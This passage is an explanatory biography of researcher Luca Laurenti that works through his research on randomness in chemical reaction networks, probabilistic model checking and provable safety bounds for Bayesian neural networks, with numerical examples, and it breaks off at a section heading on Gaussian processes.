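# Luca Laurenti's research career, from formal verification at Oxford to systems and control at TU Delft

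## Posts at Oxford and Delft, and the problem he works on

Luca Laurenti (born 1989) is a computer scientist from Umbria, Italy, who studies stochastic systems. The next state of such a system is partly random, so the system meets a requirement only with some probability. Laurenti calculates that probability or proves bounds on it. He is a tenure-track assistant professor in the Delft Center for Systems and Control at TU Delft in the Netherlands. He also heads a laboratory in Turin at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry (AI4I), a research centre that the Italian government founded. AI4I's laboratory directory, *RDE Labs*, last updated in June 2026, still lists him as an assistant professor at Delft.

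Laurenti came to control engineering from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers prove mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement, rather than testing examples. Over the years he has moved from studying molecules in a cell to neural networks to vehicles and robots, while asking much the same question about them.

### Oxford

Laurenti did his doctorate in the Department of Computer Science at Oxford, as a member of Trinity College. Marta Kwiatkowska, whose students have worked on probabilistic systems since the mid-1990s, supervised him with the computer scientist Luca Cardelli as co-supervisor. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska*, a list of her past students and staff, dates the doctorate to 2014–18 and gives the thesis title as "Noise and Predictability in Molecular Systems". A library catalogue lists the finished work as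 Laurenti's *Noise and prediction in molecular systems* (2018). This is probably the final title, since the Oxford list also covers students who have yet to submit. The thesis is about the randomness that arises in single cells when a reaction involves only a few molecules.

His next post at Oxford was on FUN2MODEL, a European Research Council project on automated probabilistic reasoning for deep learning. Kwiatkowska's list has him there as a research officer in 2019–21, but his entry in the University of Oxford's staff directory, *Luca Laurenti*, gives his title as research associate and his leaving date as 28 February 2021.

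Several of his current co-authors were in the same group in those years. Morteza Lahijanian, his main collaborator on systems that move, was a researcher there from 2015 to 2018. Andrea Patane and Matthew Wicker began their doctorates there in 2017 and 2018, and worked with him on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values.

### Delft and Turin

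In Delft, Laurenti belongs to the center's team on networked cyber-physical systems, alongside Tamás Keviczky, Manuel Mazo and others, according to TU Delft's *About DCSC*. TU Delft's *Publications* lists a conference paper from 2021, the year he left Oxford, that he wrote with two Delft colleagues, Mazo and Giannis Delimpaltadakis, who was then a doctoral candidate. He also teaches the deep learning module of one of the university's open online courses, according to TU Delft's *4.1.2 Meet your teacher*.

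He has directed the HERALD Lab, one of the university's AI laboratories, with Arkady Zgonnikov, from the same faculty. The lab studies automated driving, particularly the difficulty automated vehicles have sharing the road with human drivers and pedestrians. According to TU Delft, it plans to combine machine learning and control theory with cognitive modelling and simulations of many interacting agents. TU Delft's *The team* lists five doctoral candidates: Steven Adams, Eduardo Figueiredo Mota, Ashwin George, Frederik Mathiesen and Julian Schumann. It does not list them by director, but at least Adams, Figueiredo Mota and Mathiesen have published with Laurenti.

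It is unclear whether HERALD is still running. *HERALD Lab*, an undated page from Mondai, the AI centre on the Delft campus, describes it in the present tense. Laurenti's author biography in Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter's *A general partitioning strategy for non-centralized control* (2025) still lists him as co-director. His biography in Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian's *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lists the Turin laboratory instead. This suggests he has stepped back from HERALD, but it is not evidence that the lab has closed.

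TU Delft's research portal groups his work under the name Team Luca Laurenti. Its 2026 entries include a journal paper with Lahijanian on the safety of stochastic systems and another, with Adams as first author, on approximating neural networks with a proven error bound. Mathiesen has contributed software, and Alessandro Riccardi, a doctoral candidate at the center in 2025, has contributed a dataset on dividing one large control problem among several controllers. The only completed doctorate among these entries is R. Coppola's *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees* (2026). TU Delft does not state Laurenti's role in it, so it should not count as a doctorate he supervised.

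His role is clearer for some of the student theses. TU Delft's *L. Laurenti* lists nine that he supervised, and they follow his own research closely. Maarten ten Voorde's concerns an inverted pendulum on a cart, a standard test problem in which the cart must move to keep the pole above it upright. Yuxing Gao studied images that fool the recognition systems of automated vehicles. Others deal with motion planning among several agents and the behaviour of whole groups of machines, and one is about noise in biochemical systems, the subject of his doctorate. A second TU Delft list under his name has twenty theses on a much wider range of subjects, including greenhouse tomatoes and an artificial pancreas, but does not show his role in them.

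In July 2025, AI4I in Turin appointed Laurenti director of its laboratory for Robust and Intelligent Autonomous Systems (RIAS), a post he was to hold alongside the one at Delft (*RIAS Lab launched*, 2025). The laboratory has two lines of research, one on safe and robust machine learning and the other on control, planning and how uncertainty spreads through a system. AI4I expects uses in driving, robotics and additive manufacturing. By June 2026 the staff included Delimpaltadakis, the co-author from 2021, as senior research scientist. It also included Simone Betteti, who works on the theory of recurrent networks and associative memory, and the doctoral student Michele Veronesi, who studies whether explanations of an AI system's output stay stable under small changes.

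A further doctoral project extends the programme to language models. AI4I funds it, Eliana Pastor of Politecnico di Torino supervises it, and Laurenti is the contact. According to the Politecnico's *Safe by Design Deep Learning* (2025), the project aims for accurate models with "quantifiable correctness guarantees".

No interview, talk or signed statement in which Laurenti addresses AI risk or regulation has been found. The closest is his first-person summary of a grant application to the Dutch research council, reproduced in TU Delft's *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*. He cites the "fragility and black box nature" of deep learning as a reason for concern about self-driving cars and smart cities, where an error may kill someone, and proposes Bayesian deep learning as the remedy. His argument is about engineering and does not address how governments or companies should act. His institute,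 AI4I, published *The OpenAI-Hugging Face case confirms that safety and research must advance together* (2026) after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In it, Nicola Franco, who directs a different laboratory there, spoke favourably of a coordinated and verifiable slowdown in AI development.

### A vehicle, an obstacle and a random push

A controller steers a vehicle along a road with an obstacle at the edge, while gusts of wind push the vehicle sideways by a random amount at every step. No controller can rule out a collision if a gust may be strong enough, but an engineer can still ask how probable a collision is within a given number of steps. This is a reachability probability, the probability that a system enters a given set of states within a given time.

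This number should be small for an obstacle and large for a destination. Many tasks involve both, so Mazouz and colleagues work with the probability that a system reaches its target in time without first entering an unsafe state. They take the value at the worst permitted starting point so that the result covers all the others.

The simplest model for such a calculation is a Markov chain, a stochastic system whose future depends only on its present state. Suppose that the vehicle has just three states: clear of the edge, near the edge, and in collision. From the clear state it stays clear with probability 0.9 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.1. From the edge, the controller brings it back with probability 0.6, it remains where it is with probability 0.2, and it hits the obstacle with probability 0.2. A collision is final. (The figures are made up for the illustration.)

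Probabilistic model checking means computing by algorithm the probability that a stochastic model satisfies a requirement written in logic. Let the requirement be that a collision within three steps has a probability of at most 5%. The algorithm works backwards. With no steps left, the probability of a collision is 1 for a vehicle that has already crashed and 0 for any other. For each additional step, the algorithm takes every state in turn, multiplies the probability of each move by the value at the state where that move ends, and adds up the products:

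*p*ₖ(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) × *p*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

Here *p*ₖ(*s*) is the probability of a collision within *k* steps from state *s*, *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, and the sum runs over all states *s*′.

| Steps left | From clear | From near the edge | From collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.26 | 1 |

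A vehicle that starts clear of the edge has a 4.2% chance of a collision, which meets the requirement, but one that starts near the edge has a 26% chance, which does not. Without a time limit, both figures rise to 100%, because a vehicle that keeps drifting to the edge will eventually hit something.

A model with three states is easy to check. A more realistic one might record the vehicle's position along two axes, its heading and its speed, with a hundred values for each, which makes 100 million states. Adding a second vehicle of the same kind squares that number, to ten thousand trillion. Storing one eight-byte number per state would then take 80 million gigabytes. This growth in the number of states until exhaustive checking becomes infeasible is called the state-space explosion. It also occurs in models of molecules, since every combination of molecule counts is a separate state. A real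 vehicle's position varies continuously, so the table above would need infinitely many columns.

Some compromise is unavoidable, and the important question is how useful the resulting number still is. The 4.2% in the table is exact only for the model. If the real gusts are stronger than the model allows, the proof does not cover them, and all formal verification has this same limitation.

A guaranteed bound is a number that provably lies on a known side of the exact value. In the example, one could save work by merging the two safe states and assuming the worst case, in which the vehicle is always near the edge. Its chance of a collision is then 0.2 at every step, or 48.8% over three steps, and the true probability cannot be higher. This bound is correct, but it is too high to show whether the vehicle meets a 5% requirement. Bounds are quite often too loose to be useful, and much of the effort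 in Laurenti's field goes into making them tighter while keeping them provable.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability of a collision by running the model many times and dividing the number of collisions by the number of runs. If 42 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is 4.2%, but the usual 95% confidence interval extends from about 3% to 5.4%, so a thousand runs are too few to tell whether the requirement holds. A hundred thousand would probably be enough. Simulation copes well with large systems, and statisticians know how to measure its error. But it cannot give certainty, and it is weakest with rare events. Even a thousand runs without a collision are compatible with a risk of 3 in 1,000.

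The remaining possibility is to approximate without an error bound, merging the two safe states again but assuming something typical about them instead of the worst. If one ignores collisions, the vehicle spends a seventh of its time near the edge in the long run, which gives an average collision risk of about 2.9% per step and 8.3% over three steps. The three-step figure is twice the true risk for a vehicle that starts clear and less than a third of the true risk for one that starts near the edge. Nothing in the calculation reveals either error. Engineers use approximations like this every day, and they can be very good, but they cannot prove that a system is safe.

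The probability of success that can be proved may be well below the one estimated by simulation. In one of Mazouz and colleagues' test systems, the controller they had computed brought the system to its target safely in about 95% of simulated runs. To prove a lower bound on this probability, they used a certificate, a function that yields such a bound if it meets certain inequalities. With a single polynomial of degree 24 for all time steps, they could prove only 77%, which would not have settled whether the controller met a requirement of 90%. With a separate polynomial of degree 6 for each step, they proved 93%, after 18 minutes of computation.

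## Doctoral work on randomness in chemical reaction networks

Both of Laurenti's supervisors had come to the study of molecules from computer science. Kwiatkowska had led the development of PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking. Her *Research Overview* describes it as useful in fields including wireless networks, robotics, quantum computing and biology. Cardelli, who worked at Microsoft Research as well as at Oxford, treated chemical reaction networks as a programming language. Such a network is a list of molecular species and the reactions that turn some into others, each with a rate. It can describe a living cell, and it can also serve as a program, because chemists can build DNA strands that carry out the reactions. Kwiatkowska and Cardelli had already used PRISM together to find a flaw in the design of a DNA device.

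### Why the exact equation becomes unsolvable

A reaction happens when the right molecules meet, and the timing of these meetings is random. This randomness averages out in a test tube, but not in a single cell, which may hold only a few copies of a given molecule. As a rule of thumb, a molecule count fluctuates by about its own square root. A count of a million fluctuates by about a thousand, or 0.1%, which is too small to notice, but a count of a hundred fluctuates by 10% and a count of four by half.

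An exact model therefore has to keep track of whole molecules. Its state is the list of counts, one for each species, and it is a Markov chain, since the next reaction depends only on the counts at present. The chemical master equation describes how the probability *P*(*x*) of each state *x* changes over time:

d*P*(*x*)/d*t* = Σ [*a*(*x* − *v*) *P*(*x* − *v*) − *a*(*x*) *P*(*x*)]

The sum is over the reactions. Each reaction changes the counts by *v* and has rate *a* in a given state, so the first term is probability flowing into *x* and the second is probability flowing out.

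There is one such equation for every reachable state, and the number of states can be very large. For example, a phosphorelay is a signalling chain in which a phosphate group passes from one protein to the next. With three proteins, each either carrying the phosphate or not, and 20 copies of each, there are 21³ = 9,261 states. With 100 copies of each, there are more than a million. A network that keeps producing new molecules has infinitely many states.

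### The 2015 approximation

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti (2015), in *Stochastic Analysis of Chemical Reaction Networks Using Linear Noise Approximation*, avoided the states altogether. They used a method that the physicist Nico van Kampen had introduced, which replaces the random counts *X* by a deterministic average plus Gaussian fluctuations:

*X*(*t*) ≈ *N*Φ(*t*) + √*N* *Z*(*t*)

*N* is the system size, which converts concentrations into numbers of molecules. Φ is the vector of concentrations that ordinary, non-random chemistry predicts. *Z* is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normally distributed. (Laurenti later used Gaussian processes for models learned from data.) This is the linear noise approximation, which some authors call the central limit approximation because each count results from many small random jumps.

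A normal distribution needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean of *Z* is zero, and its covariance *C* follows

d*C*/d*t* = *JC* + *CJ*ᵀ + *G*

The matrix *J* describes how a small change in each concentration affects the rate of change of every other, so the first two terms make existing deviations shrink or grow. *G* is the new randomness that the reactions add. The number of equations grows with the square of the number of species but does not depend on the number of molecules. The phosphorelay has seven species, including the molecule that triggers it, so it needs 7 equations for the averages and 28 for the variances and covariances.

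The approximation was decades old, and Luca Bortolussi, a mathematician at the University of Trieste, had already used it to check a restricted class of requirements. Cardelli and colleagues added a logic in which a user can state requirements on any weighted sum of counts, such as the number of one protein minus the number of another. A requirement can be about the sum's mean, its variance or the probability that it lies in a given range. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is also normal, so once the equations are solved, finding the probability takes no more work than looking up a value in a table of the normal distribution.

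Suppose that a cell produces a protein at 10 molecules per second and removes it at a rate of 0.1 per molecule per second. The mean count *m* follows d*m*/d*t* = 10 − 0.1*m* and settles at 100. For the variance *v*, the covariance equation becomes

d*v*/d*t* = −0.2*v* + 10 + 0.1*m*

The first term is negative because removal speeds up when there are too many molecules and slows down when there are too few. The other two terms are the rates of the two reactions, each of which changes the count by one. With *m* at 100, the variance also settles at 100, so the standard deviation is 10. A count of 120 is two standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding that level. The exact long-run distribution in this case is Poisson with mean 100, which also gives 2.3%.

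### How well it worked

The phosphorelay was the most informative of the four tests. Cardelli and colleagues calculated the probability, at times from 0 to 600, that at least as many copies of the third protein as of the first carried the phosphate. They checked their results against uniformisation, a standard numerical method that works through the states and is accurate here to one part in ten million.

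| Copies of each protein | Time, approximation | Time, uniformisation | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.0675 | 0.0519 |
| 32 | 0.23 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.059 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.26 seconds | over 2 hours | 0.0448 | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | over 2 hours | 0.03 | 0.0011 |

These are errors in a probability, so 0.0675 is almost seven percentage points. With 20 copies the average error is nearly as large as the maximum, so the answer was off for most of the period, whereas with 100 copies it was off only briefly. One of the requirements they checked on this network had a threshold of 98%, where an error of a few points can easily turn a pass into a fail.

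The second test was a model of gene expression with infinitely many states, in which a gene produces messenger RNA (mRNA) and the mRNA produces a protein. At the latest of four time points, the approximation took 0.56 seconds to compute an average of 167.1 mRNA molecules, and 50,000 simulations took 483 seconds to reach the same figure. The times are good evidence that the approximation is fast. The matching averages are weak evidence of its accuracy, because no reaction in the model requires two molecules to meet, and the approximation is guaranteed to get the mean right for such networks.

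The largest network was a design for a DNA circuit with 340 species and 240 reactions, related to a switch that controls cell division. It started with 90 molecules of one species and 10 of another, and the first had to stay ahead by at least 50 with a probability above 90%. The method confirmed this in 28 minutes. Neither uniformisation nor simulation was practical at this size, so Cardelli and colleagues had nothing to compare the answer with. They had the same problem with the remaining test, a cell-signalling pathway with more than 50 species, although they could compare that result with a single simulated run.

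That matters because the method has no error bound for a system of a given size. Cardelli and colleagues proved that its probabilities, means and variances at any fixed time approach the exact values as the system grows. They noted that the error also depends on the network's structure, its rates and the requirement being checked. Without a bound, the method cannot prove that a requirement holds, just as the rough average in the vehicle example could not.

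Small counts are one source of error. If production in the protein example drops to 0.4 molecules per second, the mean and variance are both 4, and the normal distribution gives a 2.3% probability of fewer than zero molecules. Distributions with several peaks are a worse problem. For example, a system might start with 50 molecules of species A and 50 of species B, and whenever an A meets a B, the pair becomes either two As or two Bs with equal probability. Eventually only one species is left, and it is equally likely to be either, so the real distribution has peaks at 100 As and at 100 Bs. The approximation instead has a single peak at 50 of each.

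### Entering a region at any time

Another gap in the 2015 logic was that, over a time interval, it gave the average of the probabilities at each moment, not the probability that something happens at least once. In the protein example, the probability that the count exceeds 120 at any given moment is only 2.3%, but it is almost certain to do so at some point over ten minutes. The second probability is usually the one that matters for safety.

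Bortolussi, Cardelli and colleagues (2018), in *Central Limit Model Checking*, found a way to calculate it. They start from the same Gaussian process, which may have hundreds of dimensions, and keep only the weighted sum that the requirement mentions. They track this single number at regular time steps and divide its possible values into small cells, each of which becomes a state of a Markov chain. The Gaussian process gives the probability of moving from one cell to another. Finally, they make the target region a state that the chain cannot leave, like the collision in the vehicle example, and run the chain forward. The answer is the probability that has accumulated in that state by the end. The size of the chain does not depend on the number of species, although a requirement with two separate conditions needs a two-dimensional grid of cells.

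They tested this on the probability that the gene-expression model produces about 175 mRNA molecules within a given time. The average never gets that high, so earlier methods that followed the average always returned zero. The new method differed from simulation by 0.75% on average and 2.2% at most, and took about five minutes. On the phosphorelay, the largest error was 11% for a system of size 400 and about 2% for one of size 800. Each calculation took around two minutes, compared with several hours for simulation. At size 400, making the time steps five times as long cut the calculation from 97 to 28 seconds but raised the largest error to 24%.

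Bortolussi and colleagues proved that the result converges to the exact probability as the system grows and the steps and cells shrink. They knew how to bound the error from the steps and cells, but knew of no explicit bound on the error from the Gaussian approximation. The proof also calls for caution because it treats the weighted sum as a Markov process, and a single number taken from a larger system generally isn't one. For example, if a protein count has been rising, mRNA is probably plentiful and the count will probably rise further. The mRNA test doesn't check for this problem, because mRNA in that model depends on nothing else. The phosphorelay test does, and its small errors at size 800 are reassuring, but only for that network.

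### Programming randomness and filtering it out

Randomness can also be useful. Some bacteria stop growing at random, and those that do can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and Laurenti (2016), in *Programming Discrete Distributions with Chemical Reaction Networks*, showed how to design a network whose final number of output molecules follows any chosen distribution over finitely many values. In their example, the network produces 2, 5 or 10 output molecules with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A single molecule turns into one of three triggers, at rates proportional to those probabilities, and the trigger then converts its own stock of 2, 5 or 10 molecules into the output.

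This takes two reactions for every possible value, so they also looked for shortcuts. One starts from the two competing reactions between A and B described above. If A can also turn into B by itself, and B into A, and all four reactions have the same rate, the two peaks disappear and every split of the molecules becomes equally likely. Cardelli has since written Kaemika, a programming language for chemical reactions. According to Chakravarty, who used it for a doctoral thesis, the linear noise approximation takes a single click in Kaemika.

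Most of the time, though, a cell has to keep randomness down. Cardelli was already studying this with Attila Csikász-Nagy of King's College London and Pázmány Péter Catholic University in Budapest. In *Noise Reduction in Complex Biological Switches* (2016), they and their colleagues had investigated whether more complex networks are less noisy. Laurenti joined them for a study of molecular filters, networks that turn a fluctuating signal into a steadier one, and carried out the research himself.

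Laurenti, Csikasz-Nagy and colleagues' *Molecular Filters for Noise Reduction* (2018) measures noise by the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution such as the one in the protein example. In the simplest filter, the input molecule triggers production of an output molecule that later decays. The paper proves that this filter cannot bring the ratio below 1 unless input and output are negatively correlated, for instance through feedback. A filter that produces two kinds of molecule in pairs, with the two kinds then destroying each other, can bring the ratio down to one half. A more elaborate version can in theory bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

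The results for the two stronger filters depend on the linear noise approximation and are supported by simulations. Laurenti and colleagues suggested that microRNAs, short molecules that block protein production, may work this way in animal cells, but no experiment had confirmed it.

Cardelli, Laurenti and Csikasz-Nagy (2020), in *Coupled membrane transporters reduce noise*, found the same ratio of one half for proteins that carry two kinds of molecule across a cell membrane together, if the molecules outside follow a Poisson distribution and breakdown inside the cell is negligible. They also compared the approximation with the master equation for one such transporter. The variances agreed. The means differed slightly, but the difference was already negligible at a few tens of molecules.

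## Safety bounds for Bayesian neural networks

Towards the end of his doctorate, Laurenti began to apply the mathematics of random processes to machine learning models. He worked on this with two of Kwiatkowska's doctoral students, Andrea Patane, who wrote his thesis on the robustness of Gaussian processes, and Matthew Wicker, who wrote his on the robustness of Bayesian neural networks. Both then stayed in the group as researchers, Patane in 2020–21 and Wicker in 2021–22, according to the University of Oxford.

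By February 2025 Wicker was lecturing at Imperial College London and held a research post at the Alan Turing Institute, according to *Proving the Robustness of Learning Algorithms* (2025), a seminar announcement from STAI CDT, a British doctoral training centre. Patane became an assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin, and a paper from January 2026 still gives that affiliation. He may have left, because Trinity's undated *Academic Staff* list doesn't name him, though a few of its entries have no name.

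### Gaussian processes as learned models

In the work on molecules, a Gaussian process described how a count fluctuates over time. In machine learning, the input can be anything measurable, such as a patient's test results, and the randomness expresses uncertainty about which function produced the data. The model starts with a wide range of possible functions and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. Its predictions are therefore fairly certain near the training data and uncertain far from them.

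If such a model recommends a dose of medicine, a small error in one test result should not change the dose by much. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, first posted in 2018, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues defined robustness as the probability that the prediction stays within a chosen distance δ of its original value for every input in a set around the original input.

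At a single input, the prediction has a normal distribution, so the probability of a large deviation is easy to look up. The probability is harder to find for the whole set, because the set contains infinitely many inputs and a large deviation at any of them counts as a failure. The same problem arose with the protein count over a time interval.

In slides with the same title, Patane used neural networks as the case study. This is possible because a very wide network with random weights behaves almost like a Gaussian process. A real network has a limited width, however, and nobody could calculate how much error came from treating it as a Gaussian process. The Gaussian-process work continued separately. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patane, Blaas and colleagues (2022) studied whether a model's decision stays the same under bounded changes to the input. Their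 experiments suggested that robustness improves when the posterior is more accurate.

### A distribution over networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data. Bayesian training starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that expresses what seems plausible before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

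*p*(*w* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *w*) × *p*(*w*)

The first factor on the right measures how well weights *w* explain the data *D*, and the second is the prior. The result is the posterior, the distribution over the weights after accounting for the training data. Each set of weights drawn from it gives an ordinary network. If many such networks give different outputs for the same image, the model's prediction for that image is uncertain.

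No one can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic network, so Laurenti and his colleagues compared three approximations. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a normal one, to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs a Markov chain that visits sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. It assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but it is hard to use on large networks. Monte Carlo dropout switches parts of the network off at random and treats the resulting variation in output as uncertainty.

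Any of these networks may be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the output, for instance by changing the pixels in an image of a traffic sign by amounts too small to notice. Testing a network on a thousand altered images cannot rule out adversarial examples, because they may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images.

### Checking a sample of networks

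In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues combined sampling with existing methods for checking ordinary networks. Their procedure repeatedly draws a set of weights from the posterior and checks whether any permitted change to the input alters the resulting network's output by more than a given amount. The share of sampled networks that fail this check is an estimate of the probability of failure.

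A concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, determines when to stop. For an error of at most θ, except with probability γ, the Chernoff bound requires

*n* > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. Cardelli and colleagues set both numbers to 0.075, which gives 292. A second inequality, due to the mathematician Pascal Massart, needs fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. After each check, the procedure recalculates the required number and stops as soon as it has enough. At a robustness probability above about 90%, for example, 181 networks suffice. These savings matter because every check can be expensive. An error of one percentage point with 99% confidence would take about 26,500 networks by the Chernoff bound.

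They first tested a network with 512 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens in MNIST images. The checking method could not handle changes to the whole image, so they allowed changes to only one small part. As the permitted change grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 with dropout, as if there were hardly any uncertainty about the weights. The three methods had similar accuracy, so an accuracy test alone would not have shown this difference.

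Laurenti and his colleagues replaced the exhaustive check with two well-known attacks for all ten digits and for a network with over four million weights that distinguishes two kinds of German traffic sign. Each digit took about two minutes on average. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network was the most robust on the traffic signs, although it was sometimes less accurate than the others. The statistical guarantee is weaker here than it looks because it covers only how often these two attacks succeed, and a network that withstands both may still fail against another.

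Rhiannon Michelmore (now publishing as Falconmore), another of Kwiatkowska's doctoral students, led a team including Wicker and Laurenti in applying Bayesian neural networks to driving. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2020) concerns networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. The team ran them in a simulator and estimated the probability that the car stays safe for a limited time in a given scenario. They also used the networks' uncertainty to warn of possible collisions. The estimates have known error and confidence levels, but only for the simulated scenarios.

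### Proving a lower bound

Sampling always leaves some chance that the estimate is wrong. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the estimate with a number that is provably no higher than the true probability. They defined probabilistic safety as

*P*safe(*T*, *S*) = Prob(*f*ʷ(*x*) ∈ *S* for every *x* in *T*)

Probabilistic safety is the probability that a network *f*ʷ, with weights *w* drawn from the posterior, maps every input in a set *T* to an output in a safe set *S*. This is a strict requirement. If half of the networks fail on one input in *T* and the other half fail on another, each of those inputs is safe with probability 50%, but probabilistic safety is zero.

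The method turns a question about outputs into one about weights. Some sets of weights produce a network that is safe on all of *T*, and probabilistic safety is the posterior probability of drawing one of them. The exact region of safe weights is too complicated to find, so the algorithm looks for simple pieces of it:

1. It draws a set of weights from the posterior and builds a box around it, giving every weight a lower and an upper limit.
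2. It calculates limits on the output for all inputs in *T* and all weights in the box at once.
3. If these limits lie inside *S*, it keeps the box. Otherwise it discards it.
4. After many draws, it merges overlapping boxes so that no weights count twice, and adds up the posterior probabilities of the boxes.

The second step is the core of the proof. In interval bound propagation, the algorithm works through the network layer by layer and calculates lower and upper limits for each neuron's value. If a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and its input lies between −1 and 2, their product must lie between −1.2 and 2.4, since the extremes always occur at the ends of the two ranges. The algorithm adds up the limits on these products for each neuron and passes the totals through the activation function. The results are safe but pessimistic, because the calculation treats every quantity as if it could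 take its worst value independently of the others. For a number *x* between 0 and 1, it would place *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Linear bound propagation reduces this pessimism by using sloping lines instead of constants as limits, but it takes longer.

In the simplest case, the network has a single weight and computes *f*(*x*) = *wx*, where *w* has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Inputs range from 0.9 to 1.1, and outputs from 0 to 1.5 are safe. For weights between 0.8 and 1.2, the output lies between 0.72 and 1.32, so this whole box of weights is safe. The box extends two standard deviations on each side of the mean, so probabilistic safety is at least 95.4%. A box from 0.7 to 1.3 gives outputs up to 1.43 and raises the bound to 99.7%. A box from 0.6 to 1.4 fails because the output could reach 1.54, and it adds nothing to the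 bound even though most of its weights are safe. The true probability is about 99.99%, since every weight from 0 to 1.36 is safe.

With several weights and a posterior in which they are independent and normal, the probability of a box is the product of one such term per weight:

*P*safe ≥ Σᵢ Πⱼ [Φ((*u*ᵢⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((*l*ᵢⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)]

The sum runs over the boxes and the product over the weights. The numbers *l* and *u* are the limits of a box, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

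### Aircraft and handwritten digits

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a network for advising pilots on how to avoid collisions. The network takes four numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores nine possible instructions. It has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 7,000 weights. They trained it on roughly five million examples, and it reached 91% accuracy on test data.

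The first two requirements were that a strong descent and a strong climb, respectively, must be the highest-scoring instruction throughout a chosen set of situations. The other two were that these instructions must never score highest in another set.

| Requirement | Bound, intervals | Time, intervals | Bound, lines | Time, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 97.39% | 136 seconds | 97.98% | 723 seconds |
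| Always climb | 97.01% | 117 seconds | 98.67% | 628 seconds |
| Never descend | 99.99% | 26 seconds | 99.99% | 139 seconds |
| Never climb | 99.99% | 26 seconds | 99.99% | 148 seconds |

These bounds are strong, and linear propagation took extra time but improved them little. They do not show that the network is safe to fly with, because the proof covers only the chosen situations. Outside them, the network may well make some of the errors counted in its 9% error rate. It is also unclear from the bound whether the remaining 2 or 3% of networks are unsafe or the method merely failed to prove them safe.

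On MNIST, the networks were up to hundreds of times larger. For one with two layers of 256 neurons, the bound exceeded 90% on more than half of 100 test images. With 512 neurons per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, each pixel could change by only 0.001 in the two-layer tests. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about a quarter of one step on a standard 256-step grey scale.

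This is because a box covers little of the probability when a network has many weights. A box that extends two standard deviations on each side contains 95.4% of the probability for one weight but only about 1% for a hundred independent weights. To contain 90% for a million weights, a single box would have to extend about 5.3 standard deviations on each side, and every network in it would have to be safe. A box that wide can meet this condition only when the changes to the input are small.

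The bound applies to the approximate posterior, not the true one. Variational inference with independent normal weights is convenient because the probability that the weights fall within a box has an exact formula. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which makes fewer assumptions, the algorithm must estimate that probability by sampling, so the bound is less certain.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio later improved the search for safe weights in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024). Their method expands each box in stages, using the network's gradient to decide which weights can vary further. They reported bounds up to 40% tighter than the previous best on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

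In practice, a Bayesian neural network usually makes one decision by combining the predictions of many sampled networks, and that decision can be right even when some of the networks are wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, a later paper by Wicker, Patane, Laurenti and Kwiatkowska, therefore adds a method for proving that the combined decision stays within a safe set.

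### Are Bayesian networks naturally robust?

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), by Ginevra Carbone, Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and others, claims that Bayesian networks are robust in general under certain conditions, rather than proving that a particular network is safe. A gradient-based attack calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. Against a Bayesian network, the attacker has to average this direction over the posterior. Carbone and her colleagues proved that the average vanishes in the limit of unlimited data and an infinitely large network. Each network drawn from the posterior may be vulnerable, but the directions that increase their errors differ and cancel out. Experiments on MNIST and on images of clothing supported the argument for networks of ordinary size.

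Feng, Rudner, Tsilivis and Kempe reached the opposite conclusion about real networks in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). They found that fairly simple attacks succeeded against Bayesian networks trained with the best available methods, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and attributed earlier reports of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors.

The experiments give much less reason to expect the theorem's result in practice, so Bayesian training should not be treated as a defence in itself. They do not refute the theorem, which assumes unlimited data and an infinitely large network. The bounds on probabilistic safety hold either way, because they cover every input in the chosen set, however an attacker finds it.

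### Replacing a network with Gaussian processes

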